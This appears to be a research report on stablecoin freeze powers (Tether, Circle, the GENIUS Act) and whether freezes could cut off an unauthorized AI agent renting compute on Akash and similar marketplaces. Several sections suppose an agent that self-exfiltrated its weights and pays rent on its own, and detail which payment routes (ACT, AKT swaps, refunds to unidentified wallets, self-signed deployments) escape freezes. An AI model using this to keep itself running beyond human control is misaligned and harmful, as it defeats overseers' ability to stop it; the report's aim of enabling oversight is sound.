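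Issuers sometimes freeze tokens without suspecting wrongdoing. Wu and colleagues describe cases in which someone sent USDT to an unusable address, and Tether froze and destroyed the tokens so it could issue replacements. Circle froze the remaining USDC on the Flow blockchain when it stopped supporting the token there.

### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, is the first comprehensive US federal law on stablecoins. It makes issuers subject to the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, and requires them to comply with sanctions. Issuers must also have the technical ability to carry out lawful orders, so a licensed US issuer is legally required to be able to freeze tokens.

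*Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, a law firm's guide, reproduces the Act's definition of a lawful order. A competent court or an authorized federal agency must issue the order under federal law, and it must be final and valid. The order must also require the issuer to "seize, freeze, burn, or prevent the transfer of payment stablecoins", identify the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity", and be open to review or appeal.

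Foreign issuers such as Tether must register with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, according to BlockSec. They must also show that they can comply with lawful U.S. orders, including orders to freeze tokens.

The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, or 120 days after regulators issue final rules if that is earlier. BlockSec also describes a transition period that runs until mid-2028. The OCC proposed rules to implement the Act and took comments until 1 May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny*. Circle wrote in April that the Treasury was also working on rules. It is unclear whether final rules have followed. In the meantime, issuers have to obey existing sanctions law and court orders.

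The definition includes orders to destroy tokens, so a federal court might require Circle to add the ability to do so, which Circle told the Wisconsin court it lacked. An order from a state court under state law may fall outside the definition, although Circle obeyed the Wisconsin court's order to freeze. Parties could also dispute whether a temporary order, such as the one of 29 May, counts as "final". These are inferences from the wording, which regulators or courts may read differently.

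A temporary hold, in which an issuer blocks funds for a few days while someone applies for an order, would suit an emergency better. Tether's terms are already broad enough to allow one. Circle argued in April 2026 that the legal process was too slow and asked for clearer rules on acting quickly, which suggests it did not think existing law protected it enough to impose holds on its own.

### Grounds for freezing an AI agent's wallet

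Suppose an AI agent is renting machines without authorization, and an outsider has found the wallet that pays for them. No one has reported a theft, and no one knows who, if anyone, operates the agent. The Act's definition of a lawful order does not mention AI, and no public case of a freeze on such a wallet is known, so we can only infer how the existing grounds would apply.

Sanctions would fit only if the agent had a link to a person or organisation the Treasury could list, because OFAC adds blockchain addresses to a listing as identifying details. The Treasury has been willing to sanction a service, Tornado Cash, but it would still need a reason under a sanctions programme, and an agent running without permission is unlikely to be enough.

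A court could probably act without knowing who controlled the wallet. The GENIUS Act requires an order to specify tokens or accounts but does not require it to name their owner. The freezes in New York and on 30 May also show that an order can cover money whose owners are not accused of anything. Finding someone with a legal claim would be harder. The agent's former operator might claim the money in the wallet. A developer might also have a claim if the agent had copied its weights from the developer's systems without permission, but the developer would first have to discover the copying and connect it to the wallet.

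Police could ask Tether for a freeze before they had a suspect, as long as they were investigating a possible offence. An agent that had broken into a computer or stolen its starting money would give them grounds, but one that had earned its money through legal work online might not.

Of these grounds, only Tether's discretion requires neither an offence nor a claimant. According to BlockSec, Tether monitors for signs of scams, phishing and theft. Rent payments need not resemble any of these, so Tether would probably miss the agent. The outsider would have to give Tether the address and persuade it that a freeze was prudent.

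Tether would have to consider that the agent might be authorized, in which case its owner could contest the freeze. EMM Legal says such a challenge normally needs documents showing where the money came from, what the transactions were for and who ultimately owns the funds. An owner who had kept records could supply these, but an agent with no owner probably could not. A short freeze might therefore help settle whether anyone was responsible for the agent, but it would interrupt a legitimate business if the outsider was wrong.

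Circle's stated policy rules out a freeze on this basis. If Banxa is right that agents pay overwhelmingly in USDC, most agents' wallets hold a token that Circle says it will freeze only when legally compelled. Before asking Circle to freeze a wallet, the outsider would need to find someone with a legal claim and a court willing to hear it, or persuade a government agency to issue an order.

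## Where a freeze reaches between a wallet and a lease

A stablecoin issuer can freeze only the balances in its own contract, so it can no longer stop a payment once the payer exchanges the stablecoin for something else. On Akash, that exchange has always happened before the money reaches a lease. Until March 2026, tenants could pay in a token that represented USDC but that Circle did not issue. Since then, they have paid in ACT, Akash's own compute credit. Under both systems, Circle could stop a payer only before they converted their USDC.

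### Paying in USDC through a bridge

AEP-23, which Akash completed in August 2023, let tenants pay for leases in a dollar stablecoin as well as in AKT. Akash Network's *Multi Currency Support with Stable Payments* calls this "native USDC integration", but it specifies axlUSDC. Circle does not issue USDC on Akash's blockchain, so the payments relied on Axelar, a bridge that takes in tokens on one blockchain and issues substitutes on another. Axelar held USDC in a contract on Ethereum and issued one axlUSDC, a form of wrapped USDC, for each USDC it held.

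Suppose a payer has 360 USDC in an Ethereum wallet, enough for 10 days of a lease at $1.50 an hour. Under AEP-23, the payment could go as follows:

1. The payer sends 360 USDC to Axelar on Ethereum.
2. Axelar issues 360 axlUSDC. The payer moves it to Osmosis, a blockchain for trading tokens, and from there to the tenant's wallet on Akash.
3. The tenant deposits the axlUSDC in an escrow account.
4. The host withdraws its rent in axlUSDC.
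5. The host sells the axlUSDC, or sends it back through the bridge and receives USDC.

Circle can block the first step by freezing the payer's wallet before the transfer. It can also stop a particular host from redeeming its rent in the last step by freezing the host's address, since a frozen address can't receive USDC. Between those two steps, Circle's contract has no record of the tenant. It shows only that Axelar's address holds a large amount of USDC, including these 360. Other ledgers record who owns the axlUSDC, and Circle's blacklist doesn't affect those ledgers.

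Axelar's operators were slightly better placed than Circle. Because they process every transfer across the bridge, they could in principle have refused one involving a known address, but they could not have taken back tokens that had already reached Akash.

The escrow account was a second obstacle because Akash's chain holds all tenants' deposits together and records how much belongs to each deployment. Even an issuer with a blacklist on Akash itself would have found one large balance rather than a separate one for each lease.

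A payer did not need any USDC to get axlUSDC. In Akash Network's guide to stablecoin payments, users swapped AKT for axlUSDC on Osmosis and then transferred it to Akash. The plans for AEP-23 also mentioned Kado, a service that sold tokens on Osmosis for ordinary money. If Circle had frozen a payer's USDC, the payer could therefore have bought axlUSDC with other funds, without making any transfer that Circle's contract could reject.

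AEP-23 left open accepting other versions of USDC later, including USDC from an "issuance chain", presumably a blockchain on which Circle issues the token itself. That would have given Circle power over individual addresses on that chain. But when Akash replaced its payment system in 2026, the only currencies it had to convert were axlUSDC and AKT.

### Freezing the bridge's reserve

Circle could have frozen Axelar's address on Ethereum. Nobody could then have redeemed axlUSDC for USDC, and the market price of axlUSDC would probably have fallen. But the example lease would not have stopped automatically, because Akash's chain counted units of axlUSDC and did not check whether the USDC behind them was still available. The host would have continued to receive its full rent in a token it could no longer redeem.

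The host might then have closed the lease, but hosts would have had the same reason to close every other lease paid in axlUSDC. People who held axlUSDC on other blockchains and had never used Akash would also have lost access to their dollars.

Circle has frozen a shared address before. Tornado Cash pooled many people's deposits in contracts and let each depositor withdraw to a new address without revealing which deposit was theirs. Circle blacklisted those contracts after the sanctions of August 2022, leaving about $75,000 of USDC stuck in them, according to press reports. None of the depositors could withdraw it, including those with no connection to the stolen money that had prompted the sanctions. Circle could not have spared them, because the pool's purpose was to hide who owned what.

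The legal basis for that freeze later weakened. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that contracts nobody can alter are not property that the Treasury can block, and the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list the following March. But an issuer may also freeze a pool for reasons other than sanctions. Circle froze Zama's contract in May 2026 after a court order.

Circle will therefore freeze a pool when the law requires it. An outsider trying to stop one tenant would still have had a weak case for freezing Axelar's reserve, because Axelar would have been a bystander, unlike Tornado Cash, which was itself sanctioned. A court would have had to freeze the money of everyone who held axlUSDC to interfere with a $360 lease, and the workload might have kept running anyway.

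### How much of the spending was in USDC

Javed's *2025 Year in Review* gives Akash's spending in each currency for the last two full years of the old system. The last row of the table is calculated from her figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spent in AKT | 342,442 AKT | 1,941,782 AKT |
| Spent in USDC | $284,433 | $806,726 |
| Total in dollars | $1,384,554 | $3,154,814 |
| USDC as a share of the total | 21% | 26% |

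About three-quarters of the spending in 2025, or $2.35 million, was in AKT, which has no issuer that can blacklist an address. Some of those payers may have bought their AKT with a stablecoin. Circle or Tether could have stopped them by freezing the stablecoin before the purchase, but neither could freeze the AKT afterward.

The share that a USDC freeze could have affected was probably less than 26%. AEP-76, the proposal for the new payment system, refers to "existing escrowed stable balances in the console", which suggests that Akash Console held stablecoins for its users. If Javed's figures include that money, some of the USDC spending came from people who had paid by card and never held a stablecoin themselves.

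Akash's fees also gave tenants a reason to avoid USDC. Under AEP-23, the network initially took 20% of a host's earnings in USDC and 4% of those in AKT. To keep $100, a host had to charge $125 in USDC or about $104 in AKT. If hosts passed on the full difference, a tenant could cut its rent by about a sixth by paying in AKT, which no issuer could freeze.

### From axlUSDC to ACT

Akash Network's *Mainnet 17* describes the upgrade of 23 March 2026, which required ACT for new deposits and also covered leases that were already running. Polkachu's *Prop 318*, a copy of the proposal that token holders voted on, says the chain would burn the axlUSDC in existing deployments and create the same number of ACT. A tenant with 180 axlUSDC in escrow and a rent of 0.0025 axlUSDC per block would then have 180 ACT and pay 0.0025 ACT per block, so the runway would stay the same. The chain would convert leases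 in AKT gradually after the upgrade, at the current market price.

The conversion applied to open orders, bids and active leases, and even to escrow accounts that had already run out. Tenants did not have to do anything, but they could not keep paying in axlUSDC. After the chain converted their deposits, a freeze of Axelar's reserve would no longer have affected any lease on Akash.

To create new ACT, the chain burns AKT according to this formula:

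ACT created = AKT burned × price of AKT in dollars

The price is an average over about 30 minutes, which makes it harder to manipulate. In Akash Network's example, a tenant wants $1,000 of computing credit when one AKT costs $1.14. The chain burns 877.19 AKT and creates 1,000 ACT. The example leaves out a charge of up to 0.25%, which would be at most $2.50 here. At $1.50 an hour, 1,000 ACT pays for almost 28 days.

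If the payer sells 1,000 USDC for AKT on an exchange, the USDC goes to whoever sold the AKT. Freezing the payer's wallet before the sale would prevent the purchase. Freezing it afterward would block nothing, because the wallet no longer holds that USDC. Freezing the AKT seller's wallet would penalize a third party without affecting the lease.

ACT is also safer than AKT for a tenant to hold. If the tenant had kept its 877.19 AKT and the price had fallen to $0.90, it could have created only 789 ACT, enough for 22 days. The 1,000 ACT would still pay for 28 days. ACT doesn't expire, and the owner can turn it back into AKT at the current price. No stablecoin issuer controls ACT, so a tenant worried about a freeze can use it like a dollar balance.

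### What the host receives

Akash's own documents are inconsistent about how hosts get paid. According to AEP-76, the chain burns the tenant's ACT and pays the host in AKT, but according to the page on the upgrade, hosts receive ACT. Javed (2026) gives both versions in *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash*. In the main text, the chain creates AKT for the host, but in the questions at the end, hosts burn the ACT they receive.

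Akash Network's *Provider Settlement*, written for people who tested the system before its launch, describes payment and conversion as separate steps. The host first receives ACT, and the chain creates no AKT. The host then submits a second transaction that burns the ACT and returns AKT. According to the testers' instructions, the host's ACT balance should rise when a deployment closes, while the vault that holds burned AKT should stay unchanged until the second transaction.

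The upgrade page is therefore right that hosts receive ACT, and AEP-76 merges two steps into one. Blockworks' *Akash Network Token Transparency Filing* also says this. At the time of the test, hosts had to convert ACT to AKT by hand, but Akash planned to automate this, so a host with newer software may see only the AKT arrive.

Neither version involves a stablecoin. A host that has earned 100 ACT when AKT costs $1.25 can convert it into 80 AKT and sell that for any currency an exchange offers. If the host chose USDC, Circle could freeze the proceeds, but the tenant would already have paid the rent in full. Hosts can also hold their ACT and convert it later. Under AEP-23, an issuer could have made the rent hard to redeem by freezing the bridge's reserve, but the switch to ACT removed that possibility.

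### Refunds and paying for someone else

Someone other than the tenant can fund a lease, even though ACT is non-transferable. Akash Network's specification for creating ACT names two addresses, a `payer` that supplies the AKT and an `owner` that receives the ACT. A company could use one billing wallet to pay for all its teams, and a supporter could fund an agent in the same way.

The specification also lets an owner burn unused ACT and have the AKT sent to any address. Suppose a tenant spends 400 of its 1,000 ACT and then closes the deployment. The remaining 600 ACT converts to 400 AKT if AKT has risen to $1.50, or to about 667 AKT if it has fallen to $0.90. Either way, the refund is worth $600, and the tenant can have it sent to a wallet that an outsider has not yet identified.

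Tenants can't transfer ACT directly to one another, but they can transfer its value as AKT. The commands in the Akash Network's *BME Testnet Overview* include only the signing wallet and the amount, so the final software may handle the extra addresses differently from the specification.

A payer can also deposit ACT straight into the tenant's escrow account. The October 2025 upgrade made such direct deposits possible, according to Akash Network's *Akash Mainnet 14*. Javed presents them as a way for grant programmes and purchasing departments to sponsor a workload without taking control of it. If a payer had given a tenant permission to deposit the payer's money, the March upgrade was to replace that permission with one limited to the amount already deposited this way for existing deployments.

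If the payer keeps its money in AKT, an outsider who traces the deposits back to the payer would still have no issuer to ask for a freeze.

### Who can still refuse a payer

Other companies and groups still have some control over the money, but how much depends on how the tenant pays.

Console accepts card payments through Stripe, according to Horn's *Introducing*. Stripe or the payer's bank can refuse a charge, but this only stops the payer from buying new credits.

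Console's operator can do more than a card company because it manages the wallet that owns the deployment. Akash Network's *Akash Roadmap* says that the chain identifies a deployment partly by its owner's address, which for Console users is the managed wallet's address. Console already closes deployments that reach their time limit, so its operator could presumably close one for other reasons too. That would stop the workload at once and return the unspent money to an account that the operator could then suspend. An outsider who traces a workload to Console should therefore ask the operator to close the deployment rather than ask Stripe to block the card.

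This works only for tenants who use Console's managed wallets. In July 2026, Akash moved users with their own wallets to a separate program, Console Air. Akash Network's *Deploy with Console Air* explains that tenants can run it on their own computers and sign every transaction themselves, so there is no account to suspend. They can also rent machines from the command line, without either program. The minimum they can create is 10 ACT, which would take about 8.8 AKT at $1.14 per AKT.

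A tenant with its own wallet needs AKT. An exchange can turn the payer away, and some might refuse anyone with a frozen address. But Osmosis lets people swap tokens without opening an account, and under the AEP-76 plan, Console would buy AKT there too. A payer whose USDC is frozen couldn't sell it on Osmosis or anywhere else, but could still swap any other tokens for AKT.

AKT holders govern the chain and can vote for an upgrade that changes its ledger. The March upgrade rewrote the currency of every open lease, so the holders could in principle approve one that closed a particular deployment or emptied its escrow account. There is no known case of this on Akash. The March upgrade took 16 days from the start of the vote on 7 March, and at that pace a deposit covering 10 days would run out before the upgrade was complete. The vote would also be public, so the tenant could close its deployment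 first and take the refund elsewhere.

Akash can sometimes move faster. Its October 2025 upgrade introduced a shorter procedure for urgent proposals. When someone flooded the network with spam in March 2025, the developers and validators (the operators of the computers that maintain the ledger) changed transaction costs within hours, according to Javed. But that change applied to everyone, and persuading the same people to confiscate one tenant's money would probably be much harder, especially if it was unclear whether the tenant had done anything wrong.

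ACT has its own emergency stop, but nobody can use it against one tenant. The chain divides the value of the AKT in its vault by the amount of ACT in circulation. It issues a warning if this ratio falls below 0.95 and stops creating ACT if the ratio falls below 0.90. In AEP-76's larger example, the vault holds about 8.77 million AKT against 10 million ACT, so a fall in the price of AKT from $1.14 to just under $1.03 would trigger the stop. A price feed failure can also prevent anyone from creating ACT.

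Existing leases would keep running in the meantime. Javed reports that when testers triggered the stop on purpose, the chain stopped creating ACT but continued to pay hosts. Tenants could still extend their leases, since they can top up with AKT while the stop lasts.

### What the move to Solana could change

Akash's plan to move to Solana could bring stablecoin issuers back into its payments. Akash Network's announcement says holders will be able to exchange AKT one-to-one for a Solana version, but it does not say which currency leases will use. If Akash keeps ACT, an issuer will have no more power over a lease than it has now.

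If Akash accepts USDC deposits on Solana, however, whether Circle can freeze one tenant's deposit will depend on how Akash stores them. Circle issues USDC directly on Solana, without a bridge, and can freeze individual token accounts there. It could freeze the prepaid rent for a single lease if each lease had its own account, but if Akash pooled all deposits in one account, Circle would again have to freeze everyone's money to reach one tenant.

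A freeze would then cut off money the tenant has already deposited, which has never been possible on Akash. The host would stop receiving rent immediately and could close the lease without waiting for the deposit to run out, so even a 90-day deposit would give the tenant little protection.

### Other marketplaces

Other networks also sell computing power, and they differ in how customers pay. The Internet Computer is a blockchain that runs programs on its own network of machines. Golem, Nosana and io.net connect customers with people who have computers to rent, and the last two specialise in graphics processors. The table compares the broad designs of these networks as of 2025 with Akash's current design. Their terms may have changed since then, as Akash's did.

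| Marketplace | Main currency | Who holds the prepaid balance | Can a stablecoin issuer freeze that balance? | What happens when the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | ACT | The chain's escrow software | No | The lease closes at a later settlement |
| Internet Computer | Cycles, created by burning the network's ICP token | The program itself | No | The program stops working, and the network later deletes it |
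| Golem | GLM, its own token | Usually nobody, as the money stays in the customer's wallet until payment | No | The host stops work when payments stop |
| Nosana | NOS, its own token | An on-chain vault | No | The job ends at its time limit unless the customer pays to extend it |
| io.net | USDC, its own IO token or a card | The platform | Only by freezing the platform's own USDC | The rental ends with the period already paid for |

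Of these five, only io.net takes a freezable stablecoin directly. Circle could stop a customer from paying io.net in USDC, but the customer could switch to IO tokens or a card. Once the customer has paid, a freeze would have to target the platform's money, which would affect its other customers. Since io.net is a company that controls its own platform, an outsider would do better to ask it to end the rental.

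A stablecoin freeze can't directly block payments on Golem, because customers pay in GLM, which neither Circle nor Tether issues. A freeze could prevent a customer from buying more GLM with a stablecoin, but the customer could still spend any GLM it already had. If GLM itself could be frozen, a freeze would be most effective on Golem, because customers normally pay as the work proceeds and there is no deposit to keep a workload going after their money is blocked.

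An outsider has the least leverage over programs on the Internet Computer. Each program holds its own balance of cycles, and anyone can add to it, so there may be no single payer to cut off. By default, a program stops working when its balance falls to what it needs to pay for about 30 days of storage. During that time, any supporter can restart it by adding cycles, and it resumes with its data intact, unlike a workload on Akash whose escrow has run out.

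## How often and how fast Tether and Circle freeze

A freeze can stop a payer from funding a lease only if it happens while the payer still holds the stablecoin. Tether had frozen more than 11,000 addresses by August 2026, but only about a fifth of its freezes that year came within a week of the address first receiving money. Circle freezes far fewer addresses and has drawn complaints both for freezing the wrong wallets and for not freezing thieves' wallets. Both companies can act within about an hour, as they did when hackers stole more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026.

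Most of the figures come from Bitquery, BlockSec and AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*. All three companies sell blockchain analysis, so they have a commercial reason to make freezes look frequent and dangerous. BlockSec's review of 2025 recommends its own screening product. But every freeze is recorded on a public ledger, so anyone can check their counts. Their explanations for the freezes are less reliable, because the ledger doesn't record why an issuer froze an address.

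### Tether's freezes since 2017

Bitquery collected every call to the freeze and destroy functions in Tether's contracts on Ethereum and Tron, from the first freeze in November 2017 to 12 August 2026. It found 11,085 freezes of 11,045 addresses, a few of which Tether froze more than once. The addresses held a total of $5.85 billion when frozen.

Blockchains don't store past balances, so Bitquery rebuilt each one by adding every USDT transfer into the address and subtracting every transfer out, up to the freeze. It checked the results against the amounts Tether's contract publishes when Tether destroys a frozen balance, and they matched to the cent in 2,270 of 2,288 cases.

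Other counts agree. For 2025, Bitquery gives 4,166 freezes and BlockSec gives 4,163 addresses. BlockSec notes that Tether froze three of these addresses more than once, which accounts for the difference. The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* reports Tether's own total as more than 7 billion USDT. This is also consistent with the other counts, since it includes over $1.5 billion from the Binance theft, which happened after Bitquery's count ended.

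AMLBot reports 7,268 frozen USDT addresses "between 2023 and 2025", but this is probably the total since 2017. Bitquery's figures imply 3,858 freezes up to the end of 2024, and BlockSec counted 3,408 addresses in the first nine months of 2025. These add up to 7,266, only two fewer than AMLBot's number in early October 2025.

Tether has made more freezes every year since 2020. It made 246 in 2020, 715 in 2023 and 1,980 in 2024. In the first seven and a half months of 2026 it made 3,061, 87% of them on Tron, where most USDT moves because transfers cost only cents. Freezes also come in bursts. BlockSec counted 1,158 frozen addresses in July 2025 alone, more than a quarter of that year's total, and suspects a coordinated law enforcement operation.

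Among frozen addresses that held any USDT, the median balance at the time of the freeze was $53,300 on Ethereum and $64,744 on Tron. The averages were about 10 to 14 times higher because the richest tenth of these addresses on each chain held more than 80% of the money.

Tether has frozen all 180 addresses on OFAC's sanctions list, which make up less than 2% of all the addresses it has frozen. Full coverage doesn't show how quickly Tether froze them. Bitquery tried to measure the delay after each listing but gave up because OFAC publishes the date it listed a person or organisation, not the date it added each address. Some freezes therefore appeared to come 16 years late, on blockchains that did not exist at the time of the listing.

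### How much money has gone by then

Bitquery also measured the time between an address first receiving USDT and Tether freezing that address. It then calculated what share of all the money those addresses had received was gone when Tether froze them.

| Time from first funds to freeze | Gone on Ethereum | Gone on Tron |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days or less | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
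| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

On Ethereum, a freeze in the first week caught $59 of every $100 the address had received, but a freeze after six months caught less than $12. Tron addresses had less left at every stage, and those frozen in the first week had already sent on almost three-quarters of what they received.

The share rises steadily with time on Tron but not on Ethereum, although Bitquery says it does on both. On Ethereum, the two middle values are nearly the same, and the later one is slightly lower. The sharpest change there came between the first week and the rest of the first month. After that, delay made no measurable difference until six months had passed.

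The table is weaker evidence than it looks of how much money escapes when a freeze is delayed. Bitquery counts all spending, including ordinary payments. If a shop received and spent USDT for a year before being frozen, nearly all of that money would be counted as gone, even if the owner never tried to evade a freeze. The percentages are also weighted by dollars, so the addresses that handled the most money count the most. Ten addresses received 29.4% of all the money that went to frozen addresses on Ethereum, and more than 97% of what each one received had left it. No money had left the median frozen address on Ethereum.

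Still, most freezes come more than a week after the address first receives money. In 2026, Tether made 20.7% of its Ethereum freezes and 18.1% of its Tron freezes within that first week. The Ethereum share was 27.7% in 2023, so Tether is not reaching addresses sooner, though it now freezes many more of them. According to BlockSec, a third of the addresses Tether froze in 2025 were already empty.

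Bitquery measures the delay from when an address first receives money, which may be long before anyone notices the address. A delay of weeks therefore doesn't mean that Tether takes weeks to answer a request, and Bitquery regards it as mainly a detection problem. The ledger doesn't record when Tether first heard of an address, so nobody outside the company can separate the time spent finding a wallet from the time spent deciding whether to freeze it.

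Some cases suggest that Tether can act quickly once an agency points out an address. In April 2026, it froze more than $344 million at two addresses after receiving information from OFAC and US law enforcement. The Paypers reports that a day after the freeze, OFAC publicly listed the addresses as belonging to the Central Bank of Iran.

### Releases and mistakes

Tether had released 1,303 of the 11,045 addresses, or about 12%, by August 2026. For those released, the median time from freeze to release was 386 days on Ethereum and 49 days on Tron. On each chain, fewer than a quarter of the releases came within 30 days. BlockSec gives a median of 18 days for addresses that Tether froze and released in 2025, but that figure excludes addresses still frozen at the end of the year. Tether released 150 of the 4,163 addresses it froze in 2025 before the year ended.

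Bitquery describes the released addresses as false positives, meaning Tether froze them by mistake. Its evidence is that companies that label suspicious addresses had flagged only four of the 1,303 (0.3%). However, they had also flagged only 506 of the 9,742 addresses that Tether kept frozen (about 5%). The lower rate among released addresses suggests that Tether does release people with less against them. But most addresses in both groups had no flag, so the lack of one can't establish that a particular freeze was a mistake. A release can also follow an investigation that ended without charges, or the return of stolen money.

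Bitquery's totals don't support its claim that mistakes are concentrated among small balances, whose owners have little reason to pursue them. The released addresses on Ethereum had held $1.3 million on average, compared with $752,109 for all frozen Ethereum addresses with a balance. A few large accounts could have raised the average, but Bitquery gives no separate release rate for small wallets.

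Tether had destroyed the balances of 2,434 frozen addresses, worth $1.43 billion, so unfreezing those addresses would not restore their owners' funds. One day in June 2025, it destroyed just under $196 million in 24 seconds. Tether can issue replacement tokens to victims or to a government, and it says it has returned about 1.2 billion USDT this way.

### Circle's shorter list

Bitquery counted 808 Ethereum addresses frozen by Circle, about a quarter of Tether's number. Circle later reversed a much larger share of its freezes than Tether did.

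| On Ethereum | Tether | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes up to 12 August 2026 | 3,068 | 808 |
| Share later reversed | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Balance of frozen wallets on 7 October 2025 | $1.54 billion | $109 million |

Circle's higher reversal rate could reflect more mistakes, but it could also reflect the companies' different methods. Circle acts mostly on legal orders, and its policy allows it to lift a freeze when the order lapses. Tether can also close a case by destroying the frozen balance, which Circle can't do, and it has done so at 1,270 Ethereum addresses. If none of those addresses are among the releases, Tether has released about 19% of the rest, closer to Circle's 27.6%.

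AMLBot counted 372 frozen USDC addresses in October 2025, which suggests that Circle's list has grown quickly. Some of the difference between that count and 808 could be addresses that Circle had unfrozen, if AMLBot left those out. But even excluding unfrozen addresses, Circle's list would have had about 585 addresses in August 2026, over 50% more than AMLBot counted ten months earlier. AMLBot says Circle freezes addresses in rare batches, typically worth between $1 million and $5 million in months with any freezes, while Tether adds addresses almost continuously.

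Estimates of how much Circle has frozen differ by a factor of about nine. AMLBot puts the total at $109 million for 2023 to 2025. *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026), a study of how to detect money laundering in stablecoins, gives more than $1 billion, a figure from a 2025 working paper by Griffin, Mei and Wang.

AMLBot's figure covers only the USDC held in frozen Ethereum wallets on 7 October 2025, a narrower measure than its label implies. It omits USDC frozen on other blockchains and any that Circle had frozen and then released before that day. The larger figure may be a running total that includes both, but Juvinski and colleagues do not say which dates or blockchains it covers.

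Releases alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Circle has reversed about 223 freezes on Ethereum, so those reversals would have had to release an average of $4 million each to account for the missing $900 million, and AMLBot describes the amounts Circle has unfrozen as modest. Large freezes on other blockchains could make up the rest. AMLBot's $109 million is the better documented number for Ethereum in 2025, but it doesn't cover everything Circle has ever frozen.

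Both estimates are now out of date. After the Binance theft, Circle froze more than $1.1 billion in USDC, ten times AMLBot's total. *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* (Stone, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department asked a court for ownership of the frozen USDC on 23 November 2026.

### The Drift theft

The largest dispute over Circle's reluctance to freeze concerns the trading platform Drift, which lost about $280 million in a hack on 1 April 2026. The thieves moved more than $230 million in USDC from Solana to Ethereum in over 100 transactions, using a bridge that Circle runs. Cryptoast's *Circle est poursuivie en justice suite au hack* reports that ZachXBT, the investigator who had also criticised Circle's freeze of 16 business wallets, says Circle had six hours to act and did nothing. He estimates that Circle's slow or missing freezes have cost victims $420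 million since 2022.

Joshua McCollum, a Drift user, sued on behalf of all the victims. He argues that news of the theft had spread across the internet within an hour, that smaller companies took action, and that Circle knowingly let the thieves continue to use its bridge. In June, Circle asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case, arguing that accusations of inaction can't support the claims (Price, 2026, *Circle Says It's Not Liable To Crypto Users For Drift Hack*).

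CryptoPotato's *Analyst Defends Circle's No-Freeze Stance on $280M Drift Hack Funds* summarises a defence of Circle by Lorenzo Valente, director of research at the investment firm ARK Invest. He said the attackers had exploited the way Drift's market worked, which can be hard to distinguish from aggressive but legal trading, and that Circle should not decide on its own which trades are crimes. He also warned that stolen tokens reach innocent traders within minutes, so a hasty freeze could take money from them. He thought ZachXBT was inconsistent in criticising Circle for freezing 16 wallets without explanation and then, days later, for not freezing fast enough.

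The point about innocent traders is strongest some hours after a theft and weaker in the first minutes, when most of the money is still in wallets the thieves control. Someone can reasonably want Circle to be quicker with thieves and more careful with businesses, so the charge of inconsistency is less damaging than it sounds. But Valente's worry about unclear offences applies more strongly to an AI agent that only pays rent than to the Drift theft, where users had at least lost money.

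Circle's caution carries some commercial risk. Fortune (2026) reports that Tether gave money to Drift after the theft, and that the head of a Solana marketing group exchanged $45,000 of USDC for USDT to reward Tether and punish Circle. Few people seem to have followed him. The supply of USDC on Solana fell only slightly the next day and, at about $8.1 billion, was still much larger than Tether's $3 billion there.

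### An hour at Binance

Seven months after Drift, Circle acted much faster. On 29 October 2026, hackers began emptying wallets at Binance at about 4:05 p.m. New York time. The National's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) reports that they had moved most of the money within 20 minutes. The FBI later blamed North Korea.

At 4:38 p.m., Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the security group SEAL, contacted Tether. According to The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack*, Tether and Circle began freezing addresses less than 30 minutes later. At 5:18 p.m., Circle announced that it had frozen more than $800 million, and Tether followed seven minutes later with more than $1.5 billion.

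Tether says it froze the money within 30 minutes of the incident. This can only be true if the 30 minutes started at the alarm, because Monahan wrote to Tether more than 30 minutes after the first transfers.

Binance put the frozen or intercepted total at about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion affected, according to *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026). Issuers could not freeze much of the rest because it was in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* cites an estimate by the analysis company TRM Labs that the attackers still held about $2.4 billion in those two currencies.

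Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, wrote that the company had acted "in coordination with law enforcement", according to Semana's *Posible hackeo a Binance sacude al mundo de las criptomonedas* (2026). His post appeared about 73 minutes after the theft began and did not mention a court order. After Drift, Circle had said that it freezes funds only when an authority legally compels it. Either an authority compelled this freeze in that time, or Circle has become more flexible, perhaps because of the lawsuit. Either way, Circle can freeze funds in little over an hour if it considers the grounds sufficient.

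Very few freeze requests would get this treatment. Researchers and analysis companies were already watching Binance's wallets, and the FBI and the Secret Service joined the response. Even so, the first alert was ambiguous. Tom McLouth of the analysis company Chainalysis told The National that Binance could have been moving money between its own wallets, and that his team had to decide whether to label the transfers as suspected theft. Investigators would have much less information about an unknown wallet that makes small payments for computing.

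Large thefts don't always lead to large freezes. Hackers took nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and Tether says it helped freeze $9 million connected to the theft, or about 0.6% of the amount stolen. This small share is poor evidence of how quickly Tether acted, because Tether could freeze only money that the thieves held in USDT.

### Complaints about Tether

Critics fault Tether both for freezing money too easily and for acting too slowly. Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company, sued after Tether froze about 44.7 million USDT in April 2025 at the request of Bulgarian police. Riverstone argues that the police should have used the formal process for international legal assistance, and that the freeze kept it from making legitimate investments. AMLBot, which describes the case, generally approves of Tether's readiness to act but sees such lawsuits as a drawback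 of that readiness.

AMLBot has also criticised the delay between the first and last signatures on a freeze, which has let some owners move their money before the freeze took effect. Tether replied that requiring several signatures prevents any one person from freezing an account. If so, Tether accepts that some owners will escape a freeze so that it can guard against abuse by its own staff.

Another complaint is that Tether does not explain its freezes. When it froze the $344 million in April 2026, it said only that the money was connected to "unlawful conduct" and did not answer questions, according to DL News' *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime*. The Treasury's announcement a day later offered a good reason for that silence, but in other cases the owners may never learn why Tether froze their money.

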